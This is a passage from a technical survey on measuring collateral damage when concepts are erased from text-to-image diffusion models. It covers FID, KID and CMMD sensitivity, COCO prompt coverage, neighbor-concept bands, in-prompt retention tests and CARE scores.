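Lee and Pak trace the disagreement between reference sets to how the images are arranged in feature space. They measure density, using each image's distance to its 80th nearest neighbor, and effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the set varies. FID responded differently to extra steps depending on the reference set, and density accounted for 71% of those differences, while effective rank accounted for 66%.

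Most of this pattern seems to come from the contrast between faces and everything else. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and has almost the same effective rank (1,341 compared with 1,337). By either measure, FID should have worsened at least as much on MJHQ-30K, but it hardly changed. Lee and Pak also acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may be better at some subjects than others, which could explain part of the difference.

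They offer a simplified model of why the reference set matters. Suppose real images vary equally in $r$ of the $D$ directions in feature space and not at all in the others. Adding a little noise of variance $\lambda^2$ in every direction gives

$$\text{FID} \approx (D - r)\,\lambda^2.$$

Noise has much effect on FID only in directions where real images don't vary, as in the dilution example with a small standard deviation. A more varied reference set leaves fewer such directions, so FID responds less to the same noise. But with the measured effective ranks, the formula gives a response on COCO that is only about 12% smaller than on FFHQ. The model also doesn't account for FID moving in the wrong direction on COCO, as Lee and Pak point out.

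A follow-up paper gives a better explanation. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from separate directions. FID equals the average squared distance that feature vectors would have to travel to turn the real cloud into the generated one by the cheapest route, if both clouds were normally distributed. If $x$ is a point in the real cloud and $T(x)$ is its destination, then

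$$\text{FID} = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w_k\cdot(x - T(x))\right)^2\right],$$

where the $w_k$ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one direction.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps, FID against COCO was 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 contributed 24.0% of it, while the next two contributed 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the main direction, Lee and Kim used CLIP to rank COCO photographs on 24 visual contrasts, such as bright against dark. The direction best matched the contrast between a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. Stable Diffusion's pictures were simpler than COCO's photographs and became simpler still as the number of steps increased. This direction accounted for about two thirds of the resulting rise in FID.

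However, "simple against cluttered" only approximately describes this direction. When Lee and Kim built a direction from that contrast alone, it contributed 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of its rise.

Small changes in COCO FID are hard to interpret after a concept has been erased. If the edited model leaves out one of two requested objects, its pictures become simpler, which should raise FID. But cleaner backgrounds could also raise FID, and more cluttered ones might lower it.

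Lee and Kim also found the effect that the cross term predicts. When they repeated the experiment with all six reference sets, extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction each time, away from COCO and toward the face photographs. FID therefore got worse on COCO and better on faces.

Damage could also lower FID by increasing the spread of the generated images. Along the second most important direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, they had only 0.56 times the variance of COCO's images, so damage that scattered them more widely would bring their spread closer to COCO's.

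Neither paper tested an edited model, so the evidence for erasure is indirect. The papers also share an author and use the same range of steps, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Whether other distances do better

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses Inception's features but doesn't summarize them by their mean and covariance. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares images in pairs:

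$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two images' features are, $x$ and $x'$ come from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the other. The result is large if images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which applies MMD to CLIP features. A third alternative keeps FID's formula but takes the features from DINOv2.

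MMD can detect changes that FID's formula cannot. In one demonstration, Jayasumana and colleagues pulled four clusters of points apart while keeping their overall mean and covariance the same. The Fréchet distance from the starting arrangement stayed at zero, while MMD rose to 244.9. MMD also has an estimator that small samples don't inflate. When Jayasumana and colleagues ran tests on Stable Diffusion, FID needed more than 20,000 images to be reliable, whereas CMMD was consistent with far fewer.

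But MMD doesn't solve the problem of dilution. If a fraction $p$ of the images comes from a damaged distribution $Q$ and the rest from the original distribution $P$, the definition gives

$$\text{MMD}^2\bigl(P,\ (1-p)P + pQ\bigr) = p^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P, Q).$$

Ruining 1% of the images still produces only one ten-thousandth of the full distance, whichever features the evaluator uses. When the reference images are photographs, a cross term appears here too.

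KID also shares several of FID's practical failures. It favored the unfinished Muse pictures that human raters rejected. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images to lower FID, and the selection lowered KID just as effectively. When Lee and Pak repeated their analysis with KID and with DINOv2 features, the effect of extra steps still depended on the reference set. Density accounted for 76% of the differences between sets for KID and 83% for DINOv2. Lee and Kim found that the most important direction in DINOv2's features also resembled simple versus cluttered composition, although it contributed less of the total (14.0%) and matched that description less closely.

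CMMD has done better than FID in published tests. Its scores matched the raters' judgments of Muse, and they worsened from 0.721 to 1.190 when Jayasumana and colleagues replaced 20% of the image codes. *Imagen 3* reports that CMMD ranked Imagen 3 first and SDXL last, while FID and the DINOv2 distance ranked SDXL first.

Xu and colleagues found a case where FID failed but KID and CMMD did not. The FID between two separate sets of real ImageNet photographs was 1.491, but the generator RAR-XXL scored 1.482, which would make its pictures slightly more realistic than real photographs. The generator was almost 10 times as far from the reference as the real photographs were when measured by KID, and about 150 times as far when measured by CMMD.

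An evaluator who has already generated the images can compute CMMD with little extra work, so it is worth reporting alongside FID. But none of these tests involved erased models, and Lee and Pak didn't check whether CMMD depends on the reference set.

### What a high FID does show

FID works much better when an edit damages nearly every image, because few undamaged images are left to dilute the signal. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but consider large values a fairly reliable sign that training has failed.

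Komaei Koma and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions for 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity removed. The original model scored 17.87. EraseDiff scored 73.11 and Scissorhands scored 49.49, and both had lost most of their ability to follow even simple prompts. SalUn, another badly damaged model, scored 22.97.

The other 14 versions scored between 17.46 and 19.10, even though some failed badly at composition. Three of the 14, made with the EAP, FMN and RECE methods, scored better than the original. The researchers give no error margins, so the order of models within this range may be largely due to chance. A large increase in FID is good evidence of damage, but an FID close to the original's doesn't rule damage out.

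### Calibrating FID with known damage

An evaluator can test how much damage FID would register by mixing damaged images into a clean set at known, increasing fractions and seeing when the score changes.

1. Generate two batches of images with the original model, using the same captions but different seeds. One batch serves as the reference, and the other is the clean set.
2. Generate a damaged version of every image in the clean set. To imitate a missing object, for example, remove one object from each caption before generating. To imitate the loss of a neighbor concept, replace its name with something more general, such as "animal" for "donkey". Images from a model known to be broken can stand in for general loss of quality.
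3. Replace 1% of the clean set with damaged versions and compute FID against the reference batch. Repeat with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, and compute FID against photographs at each stage too.
4. Repeat the whole process with different random choices of which images to replace, and generate a few more clean batches to see how much FID varies without any damage.

Plotting FID against the fraction of damaged images gives a calibration curve. If the dilution calculation is roughly right, the curve will be almost flat at first and then steepen when the original model's images are the reference set. With photographs as the reference set, the curve will start as a straight line, which may slope downward.

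The useful result is the smallest fraction of damaged images that moves FID outside its normal variation. If FID varies by up to 0.3 points between clean batches and stays within that range until 15% of the images are damaged, an erased model with the same FID as the original could be getting almost 15% of its images wrong in that way. The limit will differ for each kind of damage, so a limit measured with blurry images can't be used for missing objects.

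The two image sets that FID compares need different seeds in this test. With the same seeds, FID would register even a tiny fraction of damaged images, and so would look more sensitive than it is after a real edit. The test takes only modest computation because the evaluator can reuse the same clean and damaged images at every fraction.

The closest published experiment is by Jayasumana and colleagues, who increased the severity of distortion across all the images instead of the share of images affected. The same problem arises with face generators, where competing models often differ by less than 5 FID points. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024) ask what such a difference means and how much a specific fault, such as consistently distorted eyes, would change the score. Nobody seems to have published a calibration curve for erased models.

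## Choosing prompts that can reveal a loss

A metric can only register damage in the pictures an evaluator generates. If erasing horse ruins a model's donkeys and no prompt asks for a donkey, then FID, CMMD and a panel of human judges will all miss it. More often a few prompts do ask for one, and the average hides them. If we divide the prompts into groups, the change in any score averaged over images is

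$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\Delta_b,$$

where $w_b$ is the share of prompts in group $b$ and $\Delta_b$ is the average change within it. A better metric can measure $\Delta_b$ more accurately, but the prompt set alone determines $w_b$. FID isn't an average over images, and it dilutes a small group even more.

### What COCO captions leave out

The photographs in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) came from Flickr searches for pairs of objects from 80 categories and for various types of scene. Paid workers then described each photograph in at least eight words, with instructions to cover the important parts of the scene, skip unimportant details and avoid giving people proper names.

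The rule about names keeps out most celebrities. Artists and cartoon characters are also rare, because few of the photographs would give a worker reason to mention one. A dog's breed probably counts as an unimportant detail.

The same paper gives a simple model for estimating how rare such mentions are. If a photograph contains some object with probability $q$, and a worker names the object when it is there with probability $p$, then a sample of $N$ captions should name it about $Nqp$ times. Chen and colleagues found that $p$ is high for nouns like "elephant" and low for adjectives like "bright".

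Published counts for styles and breeds are hard to find, so the table below uses guesses for $q$ and $p$. For breeds, the guess is that 4% of photographs show a dog and 2% of their captions name the breed. For cows, sheep and zebras, the guess is that 5% of photographs show one of these animals and 80% of their captions name it. For painters, the guess is a single mention. The last column shows how far the average CLIP score would fall if the erased model failed completely on all of these captions, losing about 12 points on each.

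| Target | Neighbor concepts | Captions naming a neighbor, out of 10,000 (estimate) | Fall in average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Monet, Cézanne, Gauguin | 1 | 0.001 |
| Beagle | Other dog breeds | 8 | 0.01 |
| Horse | Cow, sheep, zebra | 400 | 0.48 |

Losing all the other dog breeds would barely change the COCO score. COCO is much better at revealing damage to concepts close to "horse", because several of them are among its 80 categories. Donkeys are not, so COCO would still reveal little about damage to them.

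These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, but an evaluator can replace them with real counts by searching the captions for a list of neighbor names. Searching the whole validation set could also provide enough prompts for a small separate test. It has 202,520 captions for 40,504 photographs, so at the rates assumed here it would contain about 160 mentions of dog breeds. Generating more images from randomly chosen captions doesn't help, because the neighbors' share stays the same.

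### Captions that name the target

Some captions mention the concept the editor removed. One COCO caption reads "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." If the editor has successfully erased horse, the picture might show the hay and the people but no horse, and its CLIP score would fall.

If 200 of 10,000 captions mention a horse and each loses 6 points, the average falls by 0.12, which is 12 times the effect of losing all the dog breeds in the table. A method that fails to remove horses avoids this penalty, so an unfiltered test favors weak erasers.

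The evaluator should therefore remove these captions before computing any score for retained ability. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing its method, TRuST, on COCO. A filter for horse must include plurals, synonyms and subtypes such as "pony", "mare" and "foal". Someone must also check the matches by hand for false positives, since a search for "dog" will also return captions that mention hot dogs.

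Filtering by words misses captions that imply the target. "A cowboy rides across a field" doesn't mention a horse, but the original model will probably draw one. Running an object detector on the original model's pictures would catch many of these cases. The filter should not use the erased model's pictures, because different erasure methods would then be tested on different captions.

When the target is beagle, a caption that asks for "a dog" should stay in the prompt set, because the model should still be able to draw dogs after the erasure. But a caption about a beagle has to be removed when the target is dog, because a beagle is a kind of dog.

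When FID uses photographs as its reference set, the photographs paired with the removed captions should also be removed. Otherwise the reference set will contain horses that no remaining prompt mentions. A comparison of several methods should use the same filtered list for all of them and report how many captions were removed. The removed captions are still useful for testing whether the model can draw the harmless parts of a prompt.

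### Captions the model has rehearsed

Some methods train the model to preserve its behavior on ordinary prompts while they erase the target. AdvUnlearn does this with a retain set, a collection of prompts $\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}$ that the edit should leave alone. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the erasing loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c\,\sim\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t \mid \tilde c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

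The first term removes the target, using an adversarial prompt $c^*$. The second term grows when the edited model $\theta$ and the original model $\theta_o$ predict different noise for a retain prompt $\tilde c$, and $\gamma$ weights this term.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvUnlearn's default retain set consists of COCO prompts. Testing AdvUnlearn on COCO therefore shows how well the model handles the kind of prompt it was trained to retain, but not how erasure affected other kinds of prompts.

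Amara and colleagues kept this default and tested AdvUnlearn on neighbor concepts, using CLIP to classify the images. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 64.3% on objects that look like the target, and from 69.0% to 27.4% on artists with a similar style. The narrow retain set may not be the main cause, because accuracy also fell, to 65.9% and 40.3%, with ESD, which has no retain set.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers erased cat and tried different retain sets. Adding unrelated concepts such as house, elephant and boat (the last two are COCO categories) didn't prevent visible faults in pictures of related animals. Adding visually similar animals helped, although cats began to reappear as more were added. The evidence consists of example images, but it suggests that including everyday objects in the retain set does little to preserve concepts similar to the erased one.

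Rehearsing on COCO doesn't guarantee a good COCO score. Mansi and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 28.6 for AdvUnlearn after it erased nudity, compared with 31.3 for the original model. A COCO test can still expose damage in a model that rehearsed on COCO, but a good result is less informative than it would be for a model that didn't.

TRuST also trains on COCO, using a preservation loss computed on 1,000 images from a validation set of 30,000. The test prompts come from the same set. Exact duplicates could affect at most about 3% of the set and would be easy to remove. The larger problem is that the remaining prompts describe the same kinds of scene as the training images.

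Mansi and colleagues checked whether TRuST depends on this overlap. They protected 40 of 80 COCO concepts during erasure and measured the CLIP score on both the protected and unprotected halves.

| Model | Protected concepts | Held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 31.01 | 30.91 |
| After 50 steps of TRuST | 30.53 | 30.68 |

The held-out concepts lost 0.23 points, less than the 0.48 lost by the protected ones. This is good evidence that TRuST preserves more than the concepts it rehearses, and few papers on erasure include this check.

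But a split within COCO is an easy test. Most of the held-out concepts are everyday objects that an edit would be unlikely to harm much. Protecting one half of the concepts can also help the other half, as protecting cow probably helps sheep. This is more likely in COCO because its photographs came from searches for pairs of objects, so a caption about a protected concept may well mention a held-out one.

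The average could also hide a severe loss. If the 40 held-out concepts have equal weight, a 9-point fall in one and no change in the others would lower the average by only 0.23 points. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require scores for each concept.

Another experiment with TRuST shows why a concept's distance from the target matters. When Mansi and colleagues erased dog without the preservation loss, pictures of cats got worse, while those of mountains and rocks looked unaffected. They show only a few samples, but their split could be made harder by erasing dog, leaving cat and other close relatives out of the protected set, and testing on those relatives.

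### When the COCO scores tie

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, argue that COCO tests mostly measure general usability because most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased concept. Their method, TICoE, uses both text and example images to define the concept to erase. Images can make the erasure more thorough, but the model may also learn to suppress things with a similar shape or setting. Erasing guns, for instance, might also suppress cameras, because people hold up and point both.

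The researchers chose concepts that resemble the target in shape or context and used CLIP to judge whether each picture contained the requested concept. The table compares these results with scores on 10,000 COCO captions after each method erased "gun".

| Method | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 97.96% | 92.54% | 96.30% |
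| ESD | 31.76 | 0.302 | 79.59% | 68.25% | 92.59% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 0.312 | 93.88% | 87.30% | 94.44% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 34.46 | 0.310 | 91.84% | 85.71% | 92.59% |
| SPM | 33.43 | 0.310 | 89.60% | 86.43% | 90.74% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 0.304 | 53.06% | 39.68% | 55.56% |
| TICoE | 30.86 | 0.304 | 95.91% | 92.06% | 96.30% |

Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses images, ties with TICoE on the COCO CLIP score but produces a recognizable camera less than half as often. The two methods differ on FID, but UCE's FID is within 0.4 points of Co-Erasing's, even though UCE kept 87.30% on camera.

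Umbrella and cell phone are both COCO categories. Co-Erasing damaged both badly, but the average over COCO captions didn't distinguish Co-Erasing from TICoE. So even when COCO covers a damaged concept, an evaluator may have to score that concept separately to see the damage.

The results for tench, a fish, follow the same pattern. Co-Erasing and TICoE have almost identical COCO CLIP scores (0.3010 and 0.3012), but their accuracy on goldfish is 48.15% and 96.30%. Accuracy also fell more on goldfish than on whales or dolphins under UCE, Forget-Me-Not, SPM and Co-Erasing.

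Li and colleagues designed both the test and the method that scores best on it, and the test is small. Most of the percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 45 to 65 images per concept, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 90% accuracy. TICoE's lead over UCE on the concept "camera" could be due to chance, but its lead over Co-Erasing is too large for that.

The prompts also needed to be checked to make sure each one mentions its concept. One of the five published examples for "camera" describes a woman in a fashion portrait and never mentions a camera. A language model wrote many of the prompts, and errors like this are easy to miss unless someone reads them all.

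### Why COCO is still worth running

COCO captions are free, and an evaluator can use the same ones for every target. Almost every method already has a COCO result, which at least makes it straightforward to rerun the test under matching settings. A fixed set also makes it harder to choose prompts that make a favored method look good.

COCO prompts also reveal broad failures. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 13 methods to remove nudity, violence and horror, then tested the results on 10,000 COCO prompts. MACE had by far the worst FID, 51.24, and a CLIP score of 16.39, compared with 23 to 26 for most of the others. Both measures also worsened as SLD went from its medium to its strong and maximum settings, with FID rising from 24.02 to 27.72 and 33.43, and the CLIP score falling from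 25.47 to 24.66 and 23.75.

COCO is also a reasonable sample of requests for everyday scenes. If very few people ask for Cézanne, an average that barely changes when Cézanne disappears accurately measures the typical user's loss, though it is a poor measure of the loss to someone who wants a Cézanne. COCO probably understates how often people ask image generators for named artists and characters, since its captions describe photographs and its instructions discouraged caption writers from naming people.

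### Reporting results by distance from the target

The best solution is to keep COCO as one test among several and sort the other prompts into bands by how close they are to the target. There is a precedent in *nocaps* (2018), an image captioning benchmark for unfamiliar objects, which separates object classes in COCO's domain from those outside it. Some of the outside classes still closely resemble things in COCO that its captions don't cover well.

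For an erased model, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Set aside every prompt that names or clearly implies the target.
2. Choose the bands before generating any images from the erased model. For horse, the near band might contain donkey and zebra, the middle band cow, sheep and dog, and the far band bus, pizza and umbrella. The choice of neighbors needs a method of its own.
3. Give each band the same number of prompts, with similar wording. If donkeys appear in long, complicated prompts and buses in short ones, the bands will differ in difficulty as well as distance.
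4. Check the prompts against the method's retain set. If the method rehearsed some of the neighbors, report those separately from the ones it never saw.
5. Run the original model on every prompt, then report both models' scores for each band and each concept, alongside the filtered COCO result.

With 500 independent images in a band and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a loss of 10 points would be easy to detect. The same loss would be undetectable in a COCO average if only 8 of the 10,000 captions came from that band.

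The concepts in the far band also serve as controls. If they lose as much as those in the near band, the damage is probably general, and protecting more neighboring concepts is unlikely to fix it.

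## Testing the harmless part of prompts that name the erased concept

Suppose an editor has removed a painter's style from a model, and a user asks for a church beside a lake in that painter's style. The picture should no longer look like the painter's work, but it should still show a church and a lake. *In-prompt retention* measures how well the edited model draws the harmless parts of a prompt that also names the erased concept.

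Ordinary benign captions can't test whether the harmless part of a prompt survives when the prompt also names the erased concept, because none of them names it. Removal tests only check that the concept is gone. Some loss in the harmless part is likely because the words of a prompt are entangled, so an edit aimed at the painter's name can also change what "church" contributes to the picture.

### Paired prompts

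*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether a model can still draw the harmless part of a prompt that names the erased concept. One example prompt is Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. After a fine-tuning method called SDD had erased Iron Man, the model left out the fireworks as well.

The test uses two versions of each prompt, one with the target and one without. For celebrities, characters, objects and styles, ChatGPT wrote templates with a gap for the target's name. One celebrity template ends "is dancing in the rain", and its clean version is "dancing in the rain". For nudity and harmful content such as violence, the researchers took existing prompts and deleted the unwanted parts by hand.

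The erased model receives the version $p_i$ that names the target, and CLIP compares the resulting image $G(p_i)$ with the clean version $p_i^-$:

$$\text{in-prompt CLIP score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\bigl(G(p_i),\, p_i^-\bigr).$$

To check the score, 15 people compared 50 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt with two different erasure methods. They chose the image that better matched the clean prompt, and the score matched their choice 86.9% of the time. This rose to 95.2% for pairs whose scores differed by more than 3 points out of 100.

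Ren and colleagues tested ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For every method and every kind of target, the in-prompt score was lower than the CLIP score on wholly benign prompts. They caution that this comparison could be unfair because the benign prompts came from a different collection, LAION, so they also gave the erased models the clean versions of the paired prompts. The in-prompt score was still lower in almost all cases.

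Using the same text for both scores removes one explanation for the gap, but extra content in the picture could still explain it. A picture of Mickey Mouse eating a burger matches "eating a burger" less closely than a picture that shows only that. An unedited model would therefore probably show a gap too.

Results for a weak eraser called EMCID suggest that this effect is large. Ren and colleagues applied it to DPO-Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on human preferences, and a detector still found nudity in 89% of the images. EMCID's in-prompt score for nudity was 29.3, compared with 33.2 on benign prompts. SDD, which cut detected nudity to 8%, scored 26.3 in-prompt and 31.9 on benign prompts. EMCID's gap is about two thirds the size of SDD's, and very little of it can be due to successful removal. Some may come from differences between the prompt collections.

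### Neutral rewrites and a four-way comparison

A *neutral rewrite* replaces the target with a broader term and keeps the rest of the prompt. For example, "a church beside a lake in the style of Van Gogh" becomes "a painting of a church beside a lake". This is often better than deleting the target, which can leave a fragment with no subject, such as "dancing in the rain". The same approach can turn prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts likely to produce unsafe images, into tests of composition.

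The rewritten prompt needs checking with the original model, which should rarely draw the target from it if the prompt is neutral. The prompt also needs checking for leftover details that belong to the target. For example, the Iron Man prompt says he has his armor on, so replacing only his name would leave a man in armor watching the fireworks.

Running both models on both versions separates the effect of naming the target from other losses. The table gives invented figures for the share of harmless elements that appear in the pictures.

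| Model | Prompt naming the target | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 92% |
| Erased | 70% | 90% |

The erased model draws 20 percentage points fewer of the harmless elements when the prompt names the target than when a neutral rewrite leaves it out. The original model also draws 4 points fewer, perhaps because the target competes with them for space, so the edit accounts for the other 16 points. On the neutral rewrites, the erased model draws 2 points fewer than the original. This loss is ordinary collateral damage, since those prompts don't mention the target.

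### Whether to remove the target's name before scoring

An evaluator who computes CLIP similarity must choose between the full prompt and the neutral rewrite. A simplified calculation shows that each choice introduces a bias. Suppose CLIP represents the painter's style and the church scene as two directions at right angles, and represents a prompt or picture containing both as the direction halfway between them. The cosine similarities are then:

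| Picture | Full prompt | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in the painter's style | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The scene without the style | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| The style without the scene | 0.71 | 0 |

A perfect erasure scores no higher against the full prompt than a picture that keeps the style and loses the church. Scoring against the neutral rewrite distinguishes the two, but it also rewards removal, because the score rises from 0.71 to 1.00 when the style disappears, even though the scene hasn't changed. Real CLIP embeddings don't separate style from scene this neatly, but the scores should be biased in the same directions.

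George and colleagues use the CLIP score on target prompts as a proxy for in-prompt retention, but in their results weaker erasers often score highest. UCE removed Van Gogh's style from 49% of images and scored 32.5, while TILDE removed it from 95% and scored 27.1. We would expect this gap if the text used for scoring still named Van Gogh, because keeping his style would then raise the score, though TILDE may also have lost more of the scene.

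Strong removal doesn't always bring a low score. After erasing banana, a method called DUO scored 29.4 with no bananas detected, while TILDE scored 22.6 with bananas removed from 98% of images. The score doesn't show whether DUO kept more of the scene or drew other yellow fruit that CLIP rates as close to a banana.

### Asking about one element at a time

A VQA scorer, a vision-language model that answers questions about an image, avoids much of this ambiguity. The evaluator can ask "Is there a church?", "Is there a lake?" and "Is the church beside the lake?", and test removal with a separate question about the painter's style. TIFA, an established VQA measure, uses a language model to write the questions from the prompt and reports the share answered correctly. To measure in-prompt retention, the evaluator has to leave out questions about the erased concept, or successful removal will lower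 the score.

Checking for each element of a prompt separately can also reveal losses that barely change CLIP similarity. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) erased nudity with several variants of STEREO that differed only in the harmless words used to guide training. When prompted with "A person", two variants had almost identical CLIP similarities, 19.18 and 19.17, but an object detector found people at rates of 0.71 and 0.92, respectively.

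The published test closest to the church example comes from Mansi and colleagues, who erased Van Gogh's style with TRuST and generated images from 300 prompts for various objects in that style. The score for the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the score for the other concepts fell from 0.933 to 0.817. Because the original model also missed some of those other concepts, retention is calculated relative to its score, which gives $0.817/0.933$, or about 88%.

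They traced the loss to roses, flowers, trees and similar subjects, and suggest that the model associates these with Van Gogh because he painted them so often. Rewriting the prompts without his name would help to test this. If "a painting of roses" also fails, the edit has damaged the model's ability to generate roses in general. If only "roses in the style of Van Gogh" fails, the damage depends on his name.

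Evaluators should also score removal and retention together for each image, and report the share of images that lose the target and keep every harmless element. Suppose an eraser leaves half its images unchanged and turns the other half black. It removes the target 50% of the time and keeps the harmless elements 50% of the time, but the share of images that do both is 0%, which can't be seen from either average. Two erasure benchmarks include related tests. SEE tests for attributes leaking between objects, and HUB tests for "selective alignment" with the harmless part of a prompt.

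### Concepts that usually appear with the target

Roses are an example of a harmless concept at particular risk because it often appears with the target. Kim and colleagues call such concepts CARE, for "co-occurring associated retained concepts". Their examples are people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh, and fresh water for tench. They find candidates automatically:

1. The original model generates 500 images of the target, from a prompt such as "A photo of a tench".
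2. CLIP compares each image with every token in its vocabulary. The procedure keeps the 50 best matches per image, then the 100 tokens that occur most often across those lists.
3. For each token embedding $e_t$, the procedure computes $r(e_t) = \lVert e_t(I - e_c e_c^\top)\rVert$, the length of the part at right angles to the target's embedding $e_c$. A small value suggests a near-synonym, such as "naked" for nudity, and a large one suggests an irrelevant word.
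4. A clustering algorithm sorts the tokens into six groups. The procedure discards the groups with the smallest and largest average $r$.
5. Within the remaining groups, it drops any token that noticeably pulls the group's center toward the target.

This leaves 40 to 70 tokens per target. The nudity list includes "person", "woman" and "figure", but also "mistress" and "physique", so someone should still review it before using it in a test.

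The CARE score tests just one chosen concept per target. The erased model generates $S$ images from prompts that ask for the concept $w^*$, and CLIP compares each image $x_s$ with $w^*$ and a set $\mathcal{O}$ of COCO's 80 object labels:

$$\text{CARE score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \in \{w^*\}\cup\mathcal{O}} \text{CLIP}(x_s, w)\right].$$

The bracket is 1 if $w^*$ is the best match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of images for which the chosen concept is the best match. Being the best match doesn't prove that the concept is in the image. No COCO label means anything like "stars", so "stars" could be the best match for a vaguely starry picture only because "toaster" and "giraffe" fit worse.

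The prompts, such as "a calm depiction of stars" or "a person depicted in plain profile portrait", also never name the target. The CARE score therefore measures damage to a neighbor concept, not in-prompt retention. It is still relevant, because a model that can't draw a person when asked for one is unlikely to replace a nude person with a clothed one. An evaluator could adapt the score into an in-prompt test by asking for stars in Van Gogh's style and scoring only the stars.

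Kim and colleagues compared 8 to 10 existing methods per target with their own method, ReCARE:

| Method | Nudity: person | Van Gogh: stars | Tench: fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| SPM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| RECE | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
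| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Concept Ablation | – | 0.90 | – |
| SalUn | – | – | 0.96 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 0.93 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A high score for keeping the harmless part of a prompt means little if the model still generates the erased concept. Forget-Me-Not scored 0.95 for keeping fresh water, but a classifier still recognized tench, the erased concept, in 93% of its images. SalUn scored 0.96 with no tench detected on ordinary prompts, so erasing a concept doesn't have to damage the concepts around it.

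COCO FID and the CARE score rank the methods very differently. When the erased concept was Van Gogh, MACE had the best FID, 12.60, and by far the worst CARE score. The rank correlation between two measures is 1 if they put the methods in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the published results, it is 0.4 for nudity, −0.2 for Van Gogh and 0.0 for tench.

The COCO CLIP score agrees better, with correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, although about ten methods per target is too few for precise estimates. The CLIP score can still miss a severe loss. After nudity removal, MACE and AdvUnlearn had nearly equal CLIP scores (29.31 and 29.25), but their CARE scores for "person" were 0.95 and 0.36.

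The largest losses are probably real, because the CARE score correlates strongly (0.905) with human counts of images containing the chosen concept. The main exception was STEREO, whose images of people were so degraded that CLIP often failed to recognize the people in them.

Smaller differences are less reliable. UCE and RECE both score 0.83 for "person" in the main results, but 0.91 and 0.96 in a second table, which comes from a check that replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model. Kim and colleagues say the ranking stayed consistent in that check, but AdvUnlearn rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest score of all, while the original model fell from 0.97 to 0.47. ReCARE also has an advantage because it trains on the list of co-occurring words, which for nudity includes "person", the word the score tests.

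MACE's failure on stars may depend on how Ren and colleagues ran it. It had the largest drops in both in-prompt and ordinary CLIP scores, but performed well on art styles when they turned off the step that locates the target within the image. They suspect this step focuses training on the target's region and neglects the rest of the picture.

### Refusal, substitution or omission

All these scores assume that the model should still draw something. For a nude picture of a real person, a developer may prefer a refusal. For Mickey Mouse eating a burger, the developer may want another character to eat it, or may simply want Mickey gone. Two questions, "Is there a burger?" and "Is someone eating it?", give these outcomes different scores:

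| Output | Burger | Someone eating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: another character eats the burger | Yes | Yes | 2/2 |
| Omission: a burger on a table | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Refusal: a blank image or a message | No | No | 0/2 |

If omission is the goal, the second question is unfair because the image should have no one left in it to eat the burger. Choosing the clean text involves the same decision, since "a cartoon animal is eating a burger" favors substitution and "a burger" favors omission. The developer should therefore decide on the intended output before anyone drafts the rewrites or questions.

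George and colleagues argue against choosing a replacement. In their view, the erased model should change as little as possible while suppressing the target. If $p(x \mid y)$ is the original model's probability of drawing image $x$ from prompt $y$, and $E(x)$ measures how strongly the image shows the target, the ideal output follows

$$p^*(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)},$$

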